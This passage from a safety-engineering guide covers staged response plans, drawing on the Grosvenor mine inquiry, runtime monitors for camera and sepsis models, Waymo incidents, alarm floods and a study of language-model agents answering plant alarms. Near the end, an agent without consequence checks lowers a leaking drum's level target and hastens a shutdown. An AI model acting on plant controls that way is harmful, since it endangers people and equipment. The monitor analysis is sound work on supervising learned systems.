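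| Week in 2020 | Coal cut (tonnes) | Methane incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 9–15 March | 48,400 | 0 |
| 16–22 March | 147,819 | 6 |
| 23–29 March | 90,826 | 1 |
| 30 March–5 April | 126,820 | 1 |
| 6–12 April | 130,866 | 2 |
| 13–19 April | 51,690 | 0 |
| 20–26 April | 158,151 | 4 |
| 27 April–3 May | 105,343 | 0 |
| 4–6 May | 14,683 | 0 before the explosion |

The two full weeks below the limit had no incidents. The week of 27 April also had none, but high methane delayed work for about 55 hours that week.

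The mine investigated its incidents, usually thoroughly, and kept finding more gas than the drainage could remove. Its remedies were local, such as better ventilation barriers, or slow, such as extra drainage equipment due in June 2020. It did not slow production, although the chief executive of Anglo's Australian coal business told the inquiry he would have expected senior managers to propose this. The company had budgeted for 100,000 tonnes a week but did not treat that figure as a cap. On 21 April, a sensor recorded just over 5 percent methane, which is enough to explode. Staff rated the potential consequence as moderate and later lowered that rating to minor.

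On 1 May, the site's senior executive wrote that methane levels were almost unmanageable. A commercial manager, who was also worried about running out of coal storage, asked whether the mine should cut coal for 12 hours and then drain gas for 12. Nobody pursued the idea. The next day, the senior executive ordered more drainage "to allow us to keep cutting".

Martin and Clough concluded that the mine had failed to take timely and meaningful action against methane, should have reduced production, and had repeatedly exposed workers to unacceptable risk. They also found that the state's mines inspectorate should have been more proactive. A senior inspector had considered the mine's handling of methane generally effective, a view they called inappropriate given the mine's record. But the inspectorate lacked important information, because the mine had not disclosed that it had abandoned part of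 the drainage plan and had not reported every incident.

### What part the response plans played

The inquiry attributed most of the methane incidents to production that exceeded drainage capacity. It criticized the response plans mainly because they were unlikely to warn of the explosion in time.

There were two pressure waves, about 15 seconds apart. The first probably came from methane in the goaf that ignited when coal there heated itself. The mine had response plans for self-heating coal, but the readings before the accident were not high enough to suggest widespread heating under those plans. Martin and Clough think the heating was small but intense, and they found several faults in the plans:

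- There were no triggers for the stream of gas flowing out of the goaf, although staff sampled it twice a day.
- The trigger for the ratio of carbon monoxide to carbon dioxide was 0.2, apparently in error for 0.02. At 0.2, the coal is already hotter than 100°C. Before another ignition at the mine on 8 June 2020, the ratio was above 0.02 from about 4 June, but it never exceeded 0.2.
- One evacuation trigger required at least 3 parts per million of ethylene, a gas given off by hot coal, and also at least 53 litres of carbon monoxide a minute. At 52 litres a minute, no amount of ethylene would have set it off.
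- The plan for the drainage wells had no trigger based on oxygen alone. In the days before the accident, some wells were drawing gas with up to 17 percent oxygen, a sign that air was getting into the goaf.

In January 2020, a consultant recommended triggers for the goaf gas stream and for slow progress of the coal face, which gives coal more time to heat up. The mine had adopted neither by the time of the accident. It is uncertain whether better plans would have prevented the explosion. The consultant's proposed triggers for the air leaving the coal face also had faults, and Martin and Clough doubted that these triggers would have given early warning.

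Another response plan did lead to prompt action, but the action probably created a new hazard. On 2 May, the plan for unstable roof reached its top level. A team met that afternoon, and the next day workers injected more than 5,600 litres of resin to hold the rock together. The resin produces heat as it sets, and Martin and Clough consider it the probable cause of the coal heating that ignited the second explosion, which burned the workers. Draining more methane also carried a risk, because stronger suction can pull air into the goaf and help coal there heat up. The mine had planned to finish assessing this risk by 31 May, more than three weeks after the explosion.

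After an order from the inspectorate in April, an interlock also cut power to the coal cutter and conveyor when a sensor in the roadway carrying air away from the face detected 2 percent methane. The mine asked to run the machines above that level to clear fallen rock, but the inspectorate said it could not grant an exemption. The machines could start again once the reading fell, and with no daily or weekly limit on production, the same problem kept returning. A trigger that lowered the production limit after repeated incidents would have addressed the cause that the mine's own investigations had identified.

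During the inquiry, the company said it was inaccurate and unwarranted to conclude that production had to slow to avoid methane incidents. Martin and Clough could not reconcile this with the mine's own findings. After the inquiry's report was published, Anglo American (2021) called the accident unacceptable and said it was acting on the recommendations. It had committed more than A$60 million to safety measures over the previous year and was introducing a response plan for when the coal face advances slowly. It had also started treating every methane reading above 2.5 percent as a high potential incident under its own rules.

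In *Queensland Coal Mining Board of Inquiry’s part 2 report tabled in parliament* (2021), the regulator, Resources Safety and Health Queensland, welcomed the report and promised improvements, but did not respond to the specific criticism of its inspectors. In February 2022, the Office of the Work Health and Safety Prosecutor (2022) announced that it would not prosecute because it saw no reasonable prospect of a conviction. The company restarted mining at the coal face that month with the regulator's agreement, according to Mining Weekly's *Anglo American won't face charges for Grosvenor*.

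### A checklist for any staged plan

Someone reviewing a plan can use these questions for a mine, a chemical plant or a system with a learned component:

1. Does "normal" come from this site's own records, and were conditions actually safe when staff collected them?
2. Does each trigger measure the hazard or something closely connected with it? Is there a trigger for how fast the reading changes?
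3. Can one serious sign start a level by itself? Look for every "and" in the triggers, and work out what happens if only one of the conditions is met.
4. Does every possible reading belong to exactly one level? Give two people the same list of readings, including some near the boundaries, and compare their answers.
5. Does each level above normal require someone to confirm the problem or reduce the risk, as well as report it?
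6. Is there enough time? Divide the gap between triggers by the fastest credible rise, then compare the result with the time staff need to get the reading, decide and act.
7. Who carries out each action at three o'clock on a Sunday morning? Can that person stop work without asking anyone?
8. Could an action make another hazard worse, and has someone assessed this before the plan comes into use?
9. What do staff do if the monitoring fails or two instruments disagree?
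10. How long can a level last before it escalates? How many times can the same trigger recur before the company has to reduce the activity that causes it?
11. Who can change a trigger, and what prevents them from doing so when a reading is about to cross it?
12. What evidence do staff need before they return to a lower level, and who approves the return?

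## Choosing what triggers each level for a learned component

A mine can use gas readings to trigger each level of its plan, because the gas is the hazard. The gas detector at the loading bay works the same way. The camera needs different kinds of triggers, because the company also has to know when the camera has stopped being a useful safeguard, and no instrument measures that directly.

Engineers use runtime monitors for this, which are separate checks that watch a learned component in use and signal when people should not trust its output. The table lists what the company could measure, assuming the camera's software gives one answer per two-second video clip.

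| What it measures | How to compute it at the bay | How fast it reacts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Compare the light, weather and time with the approved ranges | Seconds | Errors under approved conditions |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Calculate how far a clip lies from the training pictures | One clip | Familiar-looking clips that the software misreads |
| Stated confidence | Read the score attached to each answer | One clip | Confident mistakes |
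| Disagreement | Compare the camera's answer with the gas detector's | Up to a minute, because gas has to reach the detector | Leaks that both devices miss |
| Broken output rules | Test answers against rules, such as that a plume cannot vanish between two frames | A few frames | Wrong answers that break no rule |
| Drift | Compare this week's clips and answers with those from a reference period | Weeks | Sudden failures, and changes that leave the statistics alone |
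| Near misses | Count small releases that the camera failed to register | Months | Events that nobody notices or reports |

The fast measurements are only loosely related to missed leaks. Near misses are much more closely related, but they take months to accumulate, so a plan needs both.

### Unfamiliar inputs and the gas meter

A methane meter makes a good trigger because its scale has a known danger point, the concentration at which the gas can explode. A technician can also check the meter against gas of known concentration. A novelty (or out-of-distribution) detector measures how far an input is from the training data, but no point on its scale marks where the learned component starts to miss leaks.

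Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) review these detectors from a safety engineer's point of view in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. They warn that some researchers treat "unfamiliar" as if it meant "unsafe". A system can handle an unfamiliar input well, and it can fail on a familiar one that it learned badly. At the bay, a tanker in a new colour is unfamiliar but harmless, while a faint plume on a grey day may closely resemble hundreds of training pictures labelled "no leak".

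Inputs that differ only slightly from the training data are the hardest to detect, and a detector sensitive enough to find them may also react to harmless noise in the image. Many detectors are also learned, so they have the same weaknesses as the component they check. Developers can build the detector into the model, which saves computing but makes the detector's performance depend on the model's. A separate program around the model is more independent, though developers often have to design it for that specific model.

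A detector of novel inputs has no standard test input comparable to the bottled test gas used for gas detectors. The National Academies point out that anyone who collects novel inputs will usually want to train on them, and then they are no longer novel. A detector of operating conditions has a similar weakness if it depends on a learned component. For example, a program that looks for fog in the camera's pictures will sometimes be wrong, so a light meter and a clock are better where they are sufficient.

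### An experiment with landing aircraft

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured how much such monitors help. They trained a small model to find the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft and tested it on 2,212 simulated pictures of 79 runways absent from its training data. The model made an error on 20.2 percent of the pictures, either missing the runway, outlining it too inaccurately or reporting one that was not there.

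The system had three monitors. The first compared the aircraft's position and angle with the approved approach. The second measured each picture's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges, and rejected pictures whose values were extreme compared with the training set. The third checked values inside the model and rejected those outside the ranges seen when the model answered correctly.

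| Monitor | Errors rejected | Errors accepted | Correct answers rejected | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2% | 0 | – |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Model behaviour | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

The first three columns of figures are percentages of all the pictures. Using all three monitors cuts accepted errors by almost half, from 20.2 to 10.5 percent, but this is only a little better than rejecting the same number of pictures at random. The monitors together rejected 40.8 percent of the pictures, and rejecting that many at random would have left accepted errors on 0.202 × 0.592 = 12.0 percent.

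The monitor for unfamiliar inputs did especially badly by this measure. The model got about 21 percent of the pictures this monitor rejected wrong, hardly more than the 20.2 percent it got wrong overall, as Hodge and colleagues' warning would suggest. The monitor was deliberately simple, though, and a more refined one might do better.

The results changed when Dario and colleagues damaged the pictures. Under the heaviest noise, the model was wrong on 81.6 percent of them. The monitor for unfamiliar inputs rejected all of those errors, while the monitor of model behaviour caught errors on only 4.7 percent of the pictures. The behaviour monitor depends on the model's own internal numbers, so it is least useful when something has badly disturbed the model. With medium blur, as if through frosted glass, the model was wrong on 38.6 percent of the pictures, and the monitor for unfamiliar inputs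 caught errors on only 6.0 percent.

These figures are a good reason to combine different kinds of monitor, and to check the input before the model's behaviour. But Dario and colleagues conclude that their monitors reject too many good pictures for safety-critical use. Their check of operating conditions also had to ignore fog and rain, because a monitor can enforce only the limits that some sensor measures, and the pictures came without weather data.

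### Confidence, comparisons and rules

A confidence score takes almost no effort to monitor. The National Academies want such scores to be calibrated, meaning that answers with a stated probability of 99 percent are right 99 percent of the time. Calibration takes comparatively little data, but the data must closely resemble the inputs the component will receive in use.

The bay cannot easily supply such data. Eight hours of loading produce 14,400 clips. If the camera reported "no leak" with a well-calibrated confidence of 99 percent on every clip, about 144 of them would show a leak, but the bay has one leak every two years. Useful scores would therefore all be extremely close to 100 percent, and the company has too few leaks to check whether scores that high are accurate. It is reasonable to treat low confidence as a sign of trouble, but the system should never return to a lower level because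 confidence is high.

Comparing the camera with the gas detector is more informative. If the two devices miss leaks independently, the detector catches 95 percent of the leaks the camera misses. If they share 10 percent of their failures, it catches about 86 percent. But real leaks are too rare for the comparison to show much about the camera from week to week.

The company can add comparisons at every delivery. A switch in the ground can register that a tanker has parked, and the camera's software should detect the tanker too. The company could also paint a black-and-white target on the far wall and measure its contrast in each clip with a conventional program. This is the camera trigger most like a gas meter, because it directly measures poor visibility, one cause of missed leaks, and engineers can verify the program. It cannot detect when the software misreads a plume in a clear picture.

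Rules about the output are another kind of trigger that engineers can verify. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) presents FAME, a method in which engineers write a rule with exact limits and times and a tool turns it into a small monitoring program. Yang and Wang tested it on a simulated car with a camera that detects pedestrians. The rule required the software to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres with confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 percent of video frames. The monitor used less than 0.1 percent as much computing time as the detection software.

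The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary drives. That gives 95 percent confidence that the true rate is at most 3.6 percent of drives, so a car that makes 20 such drives a day could still have a false alarm every day or two. In another 100 drives with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detection software failed 31 times without giving a warning, and the monitor flagged 29 of these failures.

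The 29 out of 31 result mainly shows that the monitor applies its rule correctly, because Yang and Wang counted a drive as a failure when the software's output broke that same rule. It doesn't show what share of all dangerous mistakes the monitor would catch.

In the two misses, the software confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, so the rule had no reported pedestrian to apply to. Yang and Wang suggest a new rule against labelling a real pedestrian as a statue. A monitor in a car would need another sensor to apply that rule, because it would have to know already that the object was a pedestrian. The same problem limits output rules at the bay, because a missed leak produces the answer "no leak", which breaks no rule.

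### How many alarms are real

Suppose the company installs a monitor that flags clips too poor for the camera to read. In 100,000 clips, 1 in 1,000 is unreadable, which makes 100 unreadable clips and 99,900 readable ones. The monitor catches 95 percent of the unreadable clips and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others:

0.95 × 100 = 95 true alarms

0.01 × 99,900 = 999 false alarms

95 / (95 + 999) = 0.087

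Only about 9 percent of the alarms are real, although the monitor sounds excellent on paper. The 100,000 clips cover about 56 hours of loading, so the monitor would raise an alarm every three minutes, and staff would soon ignore it.

Hospitals have the same problem with a much more common condition, sepsis, which is a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* examined 31,951 hospital stays, 3.3 percent of which involved sepsis. The model flagged 62 percent of the sepsis cases and gave no alert in 87.6 percent of the other stays, but only 14.5 percent of its alerts were correct.

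The company can make the monitor less sensitive. The next table assumes that the monitor scores each clip, and that the scores for readable and unreadable clips form two bell curves of equal width, whose separation matches the example above.

| Readable clips wrongly flagged | Unreadable clips caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Unreadable clips missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 4,995 | 2% | 1 |
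| 1% | 95% | 999 | 9% | 5 |
| 0.1% | 81% | 100 | 45% | 19 |
| 0.01% | 60% | 10 | 86% | 40 |

Moving from the second row to the third removes nine-tenths of the false alarms but almost quadruples the number of unreadable clips missed. The right row depends on what the alarm does. If it only adds a line to a log, the company can accept the second row, but an alarm that stops loading needs the third or fourth. Hodge and colleagues recommend specifying a detector by its catch rate at a stated false-alarm rate, because a request for a "robust" detector gives its developers no measurable target.

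Another option is to require persistence, for example two flagged clips in a row. Neighbouring clips are nearly the same picture, so whatever causes one false alarm will often cause the next. If half of the 999 false alarms continued into the next clip, about 500 would remain and only about 15 percent of alarms would be real. If errors on neighbouring clips were independent, only about 10 false alarms would remain, and the monitor would still catch about 90 percent of the unreadable clips that belong to a longer spell. Requiring two clips would also delay the alarm by two seconds, and glare that spoils a single clip would never raise one.

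The length of the window also matters. In one of Yang and Wang's drives, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian and the software's confidence dropped for three frames, which the monitor flagged. Three bad frames can break a 90 percent rule only if the window has fewer than 30 frames, so the same drop would not have broken the rule over a window of 30 or more.

### Drift and the sepsis alerts of 2020

Drift is a gradual or lasting change that shows up in statistics but not in any single clip. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 sources, distinguishes data drift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in the relationship between inputs and correct answers. Correct answers are often unavailable while a system is in use, so operators track changes in its inputs and predictions instead.

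One common measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 10 percent of clips in the reference period were darker than a certain level and 30 percent are now, the distance is at least 0.20. The trigger should be a distance large enough to matter. With 36,000 clips in each period, a standard significance test would flag a distance of about 0.01, which is a trivial change.

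Concept drift can leave such statistics unchanged. If the works starts loading a chemical with a thinner vapour, the camera may miss more leaks, but ordinary pictures of the bay will look the same. *TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing medical AI, warns of a second problem, that stable overall figures can hide drift in particular groups of patients. The works should likewise keep separate figures for evening deliveries to the bay.

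In spring 2020, the pandemic changed the mix of patients in American hospitals within weeks. Many hospitals used a model from Epic, a maker of health-record software, to alert staff to possible sepsis. At the University of Michigan, nurses reported too many alerts, and the university paused them in April, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later counted the alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's.

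| Week beginning (days from the first COVID-19 case) | Patients | Alerts a day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9.4% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |
| 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 22.8% |

Between the first of these weeks and the one beginning on day 21, alerts rose by 43 percent while the number of patients fell by 35 percent. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and more of them may have needed attention. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the model had become less accurate, and the rise in alerts does not prove that it had, but the extra alerts were a burden in either case.

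A drift trigger could have given an earlier warning. Factories often use control charts, which signal when a figure moves more than three standard deviations from its usual average. In the eight weeks before the first cases, the share of patients with an alert averaged 9.0 percent with a standard deviation of 0.43, which puts the limit at 10.3 percent. The share crossed that limit in the week beginning on day 7. The number of alerts per day did not cross its limit of 1,047 until the week beginning on day 21, around the time Michigan paused the model.

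The choice of statistic therefore made a two-week difference. This calculation relies on hindsight, and one hospital's figures would fluctuate more than the total for 24. The early signal also came from the fall in patient numbers, which the hospitals already knew about, but it would still have been a good reason to ask whether the model suited the remaining patients.

Drift statistics compare a system with its own past, so a system that was poor from the start can look stable. A control chart would therefore not have revealed an older problem with the same model. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a test of the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. When the model raised an alert, the patient had only a 12 percent chance of having sepsis.

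Developers have also built checks for individual patients. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that marks unfamiliar cases as "indeterminate" instead of making a prediction. This should reduce false alarms, but a patient whose case is marked indeterminate may still have sepsis, so someone has to review those cases.

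Hospitals now monitor more than they did, though often not very systematically. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71 percent of American hospitals in a 2024 survey used predictive AI. Of these, 79 percent evaluated or monitored models after introducing them, but only 58 percent did so for all or most of their models. The survey counted a single evaluation the same as continuous monitoring, so some of the 58 percent might notice a change like that of 2020 very late.

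Interviews suggest that some would. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* reports that most institutions used improvised monitoring methods. A medical informatics chief at one large centre recalled that nobody there had monitored anything about five years earlier, and that the first improvement was a yearly check. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a study of AI in radiology, describes a similar reliance on informal feedback, later audits and reports of harm.

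In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched a voluntary certification for their use of AI. Monitoring is one of the five areas it covers, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. The programme does not certify individual products, so a certified hospital could still use a model with a 12 percent hit rate.

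### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, either because another safeguard worked or because of luck. Grosvenor's repeated methane incidents were near misses, and they gave a clearer warning than most of the mine's triggers did. Missed leaks at the bay are too rare for their count to be a useful trigger, so the company needs to count smaller events that happen more often.

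Suppose a driver disconnects a hose four times a week, each time releasing a visible puff of vapour too small to be dangerous. The operator records each puff, and someone checks whether the camera registered it. If the camera normally misses 1 in 20, it will miss two or three of the 52 puffs in a quarter. A trigger of seven misses would cause a false alarm in fewer than 2 percent of quarters. If the miss rate tripled, the count would reach seven within a quarter about two-thirds of the time.

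That is slow, but it tests the camera on real vapour in the bay's actual weather. The count depends on operators reporting misses, so a quarter with none recorded may mean that they have stopped looking. Automatic records help. FAME, for example, saves the input, the wrong output and the broken rule each time its monitor detects a violation, but it cannot save a mistake that broke no rule.

### Triggers for the loading bay

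The company can now assign triggers to levels. In this plan, any one trigger is enough to start a level, and if triggers for several levels occur, the highest level applies.

| Level | Meaning | Triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The evidence for the camera still holds | None of those below |
| 1 | The evidence may be out of date | The monitor flags more than 2 percent of clips in a week; more than a quarter of loading hours fall in low sun; the camera misses seven puffs in a quarter |
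| 2 | The camera may be unable to detect a leak now | The wall target is too faint in three clips in a row; the software fails to detect a parked tanker; the camera or its monitors stop sending data |
| 3 | The bay may have no working leak sensor | A level 2 trigger occurs while the gas detector is out of service; a person finds a leak that both devices missed |

The monitor that flags unreadable clips is used only at level 1, and only through the share of clips it flags each week. About 9 percent of its alarms are real, which is too few for a single alarm to justify stopping a delivery. The weekly share is more useful. It is about 1.1 percent in normal conditions, so a rise to 2 percent means that something about the bay or the camera has probably changed. Level 2 relies on the wall target and the parking switch because engineers can test both at any time.

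These numbers are starting values. Before any trigger affects loading, the company should record the monitors' output for a few months and count how often each trigger would have started its level. Cliff's objection to copying triggers from another mine also applies here, since a threshold from a bay with different light would be little better than a guess.

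## Choosing the response at each level and who carries it out

The loading bay now has triggers for three levels but no actions. The company's options, roughly from mild to severe, are to collect more data, make the system act more cautiously, ask a person, narrow the operating conditions, hand over to something simpler, or stop. Each response needs some preparation before the trigger occurs, and even the mild ones can add risk in the wrong situation.

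### Watching more closely and acting more cautiously

Extra logging and sampling suit level 1, where the evidence for the camera has become doubtful but nothing has gone wrong. Someone has to read the results and decide what to do by a fixed date. Without that date, the company has the kind of plan Cliff criticized, in which the middle levels only pass on information.

Closer monitoring can increase the risk if people do it in person. Suppose staff check on the camera by standing in the bay, so that someone is present 60 percent of the time instead of 50. The unprotected risk rises to 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.03 deaths a year, and the required risk reduction rises from a factor of 250 to 300. The sensors and valve reduce the risk by a factor of 286 at most, so the inspections alone would make the bay miss its target. Staff should watch recordings instead.

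A system that acts more cautiously continues its task with a wider safety margin. For example, a car slows down, or the camera closes the valve on weaker evidence. This helps only if a wider margin reduces the danger. Slowing down gives a car more time to stop for a pedestrian, but it doesn't make a road safe to cross when the floodwater is too deep.

On 20 April 2026, an empty car from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio, Texas. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's filing with the American road safety regulator, states that the car detected water it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. The flood washed it into a creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Slowing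 down was too weak a response to the hazard the car had detected. According to the filing, all 3,791 recalled vehicles had the same defect and might slow for such a flood on faster roads without stopping.

At the loading bay, a more sensitive camera would catch more leaks, but it would also cause more false closures, which strain the hoses. In the earlier example, strain from false closures doubled the required risk reduction. Filling the tanker more slowly is a better precaution because a leak would release less of the chemical each minute, although a smaller leak is harder for both sensors to detect.

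### Asking a person: the San Francisco power cut

A system that requests help needs someone who can answer in time, a working connection, and something safe to do while it waits. The person can also answer wrongly, as a remote agent did when a Waymo car sent a question about a school bus.

On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power. Waymo's cars treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. Some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the check as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and the check had worked in smaller power cuts. This time, the company paused its service, directed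 the cars to pull over, and returned them to its depots in waves.

Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that about 70 people are on duty at any time to help its whole fleet (CBS News, *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*). The fleet had more than 2,500 cars at the time of the power cut (Insurance Journal, *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*), or about 36 per person on duty. There were 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections. The full number is unknown because a Waymo lawyer called it a trade secret at a state hearing in January (SFist, *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing*, 2026).

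These figures do not fully explain the overload. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 people could give 8,400 answers an hour, more than one for every dark signal the cars crossed that day. The requests must have taken much longer, arrived in a short burst or failed to get through. CBS News reports that the cars lost contact when the mobile network failed, but Waymo's account does not mention this. Smith suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor systems for ranking and assigning requests may have been another cause. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff who answered requests in order of arrival could have spent time on a car that had no room to move.

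Police officers had to help move cars at four or more intersections, and one city employee who called Waymo was on hold for nearly an hour, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. People outside the company, who already had an emergency to deal with, therefore had to carry out part of the response. Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings, two academics who study autonomous vehicles, told Insurance Journal that operators should face extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. This seems reasonable, because a single power cut can trigger help requests from every car in a city at once.

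### How fast a queue grows

Suppose a robotaxi company has 20 remote staff, and each request from a car takes one of them 30 seconds. Together they can handle 2,400 requests an hour. On an ordinary day, the cars make 1,200 requests an hour and rarely wait.

A power cut raises demand to 3,600 requests an hour, and the queue grows by the difference, 1,200 an hour. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting. A new one has to wait for all of them:

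600 / 2,400 = 0.25 hours, or 15 minutes

If demand then returns to 1,200, the team has spare capacity of 1,200 an hour and needs another half hour to clear the queue. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Situation | Requests per hour | Cleared per hour | Waiting after half an hour | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 staff, 30 seconds each | 3,600 | 2,400 | 600 | 15 minutes |
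| 20 staff, but unusual scenes take 45 seconds each | 3,600 | 1,600 | 1,000 | 37.5 minutes |
| 25 staff, 30 seconds each | 3,600 | 3,000 | 300 | 6 minutes |
| 20 staff, and cars ask half as often | 1,800 | 2,400 | Almost none | Seconds |

The second row is probably the most realistic, since a shared emergency tends to make questions both harder and more frequent. The real queue could be even longer, because each stopped car can block others, which then send requests for help too.

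A company that staffs for average demand assumes that cars get confused independently. A power cut is a common cause that can confuse many cars at once, just as low sun can blind several cameras, so the company should test its staffing against the largest shared event it can think of. In this example, reducing the number of questions helps more than adding five staff. Waymo chose this remedy, giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark signals more decisively. But people then check fewer crossings, so the company needs better evidence that the cars cross safely by themselves.

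The company also needs a trigger based on the queue. If no car should wait longer than two minutes, the company has to act when 80 requests are waiting, because the team clears 80 in two minutes. In the first row, the queue reaches 80 only four minutes after the power cut. That leaves little time for a meeting, so the dispatch software should automatically stop sending cars into the area and park those that have not yet reached a dark signal.

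### Alarm management

Control rooms face the same queueing problem with alarms. On 24 July 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, was followed by fires. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists several causes. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, and the company had modified the plant without assessing the consequences. The displays gave operators no overview of the process, and there were too many alarms for them to respond effectively. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

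The accident led the regulator to take a more critical approach to alarms and produce guidance, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* reports the limits on alarm rates that the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA) published in 1999. The table also gives the usual definition of an alarm flood, from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE).

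| Alarms in ten minutes | Equivalent per hour | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 6 | The goal |
| 2 | 12 | Manageable |
| 5 | 30 | Probably too demanding |
| More than 10 | More than 60 | A flood, which ends when the rate falls below 5 |

The International Society of Automation (ISA) gives nearly the same limits but notes that not everyone agrees with them, and that they depend on the process and on how complicated each response is. Real control rooms often exceed the goal. One study of 37 operator consoles found an average of 2.3 alarms in ten minutes during normal operation. Averages don't show the worst periods. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, the peak in poor systems often exceeds 250 alarms in ten minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds, and operators are likely to miss important ones.

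The last section's monitor for unreadable clips raised 1,094 alarms in about 56 hours, or nearly 20 an hour. That exceeds the manageable rate even without alarms from the rest of the plant. If the monitor were made less sensitive, so that it wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of readable clips, it would raise about three alarms an hour, which would still use up half of the goal.

Reducing the sensitivity therefore solves only part of the problem. Under IChemE's definition, an alarm must signal a problem that requires the operator to act, so a message that requires no action belongs in a log. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* adds that operators must have time to respond before the situation escalates. By these tests, none of the bay's level 1 triggers should sound an alarm, and they can go in a weekly report because nobody has to act on them within minutes.

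Alarms with a shared cause should be grouped. If one control room supervises forty bays and the evening sun makes the wall target too faint in all of them, the operator would receive forty alarms within minutes. A single message listing the affected bays would be much easier to handle, provided that the first action in each bay is automatic.

### AI agents that answer alarms

If people cannot keep up, a company might let an AI agent respond instead. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tests this on a simulated plant that makes acetone. The plant has 22 alarms and 11 protective interlocks, six of which shut it down. When something goes wrong, a language model receives the readings, a list of likely faults and information about the equipment, then proposes up to three commands. It can start a standby pump or change a target such as the feed rate, but it cannot alter or bypass the interlocks.

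The study compares five ways to check a proposal before the plant carries it out. The first checks only that the command is valid. The second uses another call to the same model to judge the proposal. The third simulates the next 30 minutes with an exact copy of the plant. The fourth applies fixed rules about evidence, hazards, authority and procedure, and the fifth adds a simulation to those rules.

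Each of 20 scenarios contained one to three faults, such as a failed pump or a leaking drum. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of them. The table shows how many ended in a stop with an agent.

| Model | Valid command only | Second AI call | Simulation | Fixed rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, decisions only on new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
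| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

The last three models also made decisions only when new events occurred. All the agents avoided some stops, most easily when a pump had failed and a standby was available. Fixed rules helped the smallest model most, though Vyas and Mercangöz caution that the required paperwork may have prompted it to act, as well as filtering out bad actions. The second AI call made results worse in two of the five rows. It used the same model as the proposal, so the two could easily share mistakes.

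An agent could also make things worse. In one scenario, liquid was leaking from a drum, and an agent with no check on the consequences of its actions lowered the drum's target level. The control system then drew out more liquid, and the plant stopped about 23 minutes into the run instead of about 46. In a smaller follow-up test, giving models more information about the process in several different ways did not prevent similar mistakes.

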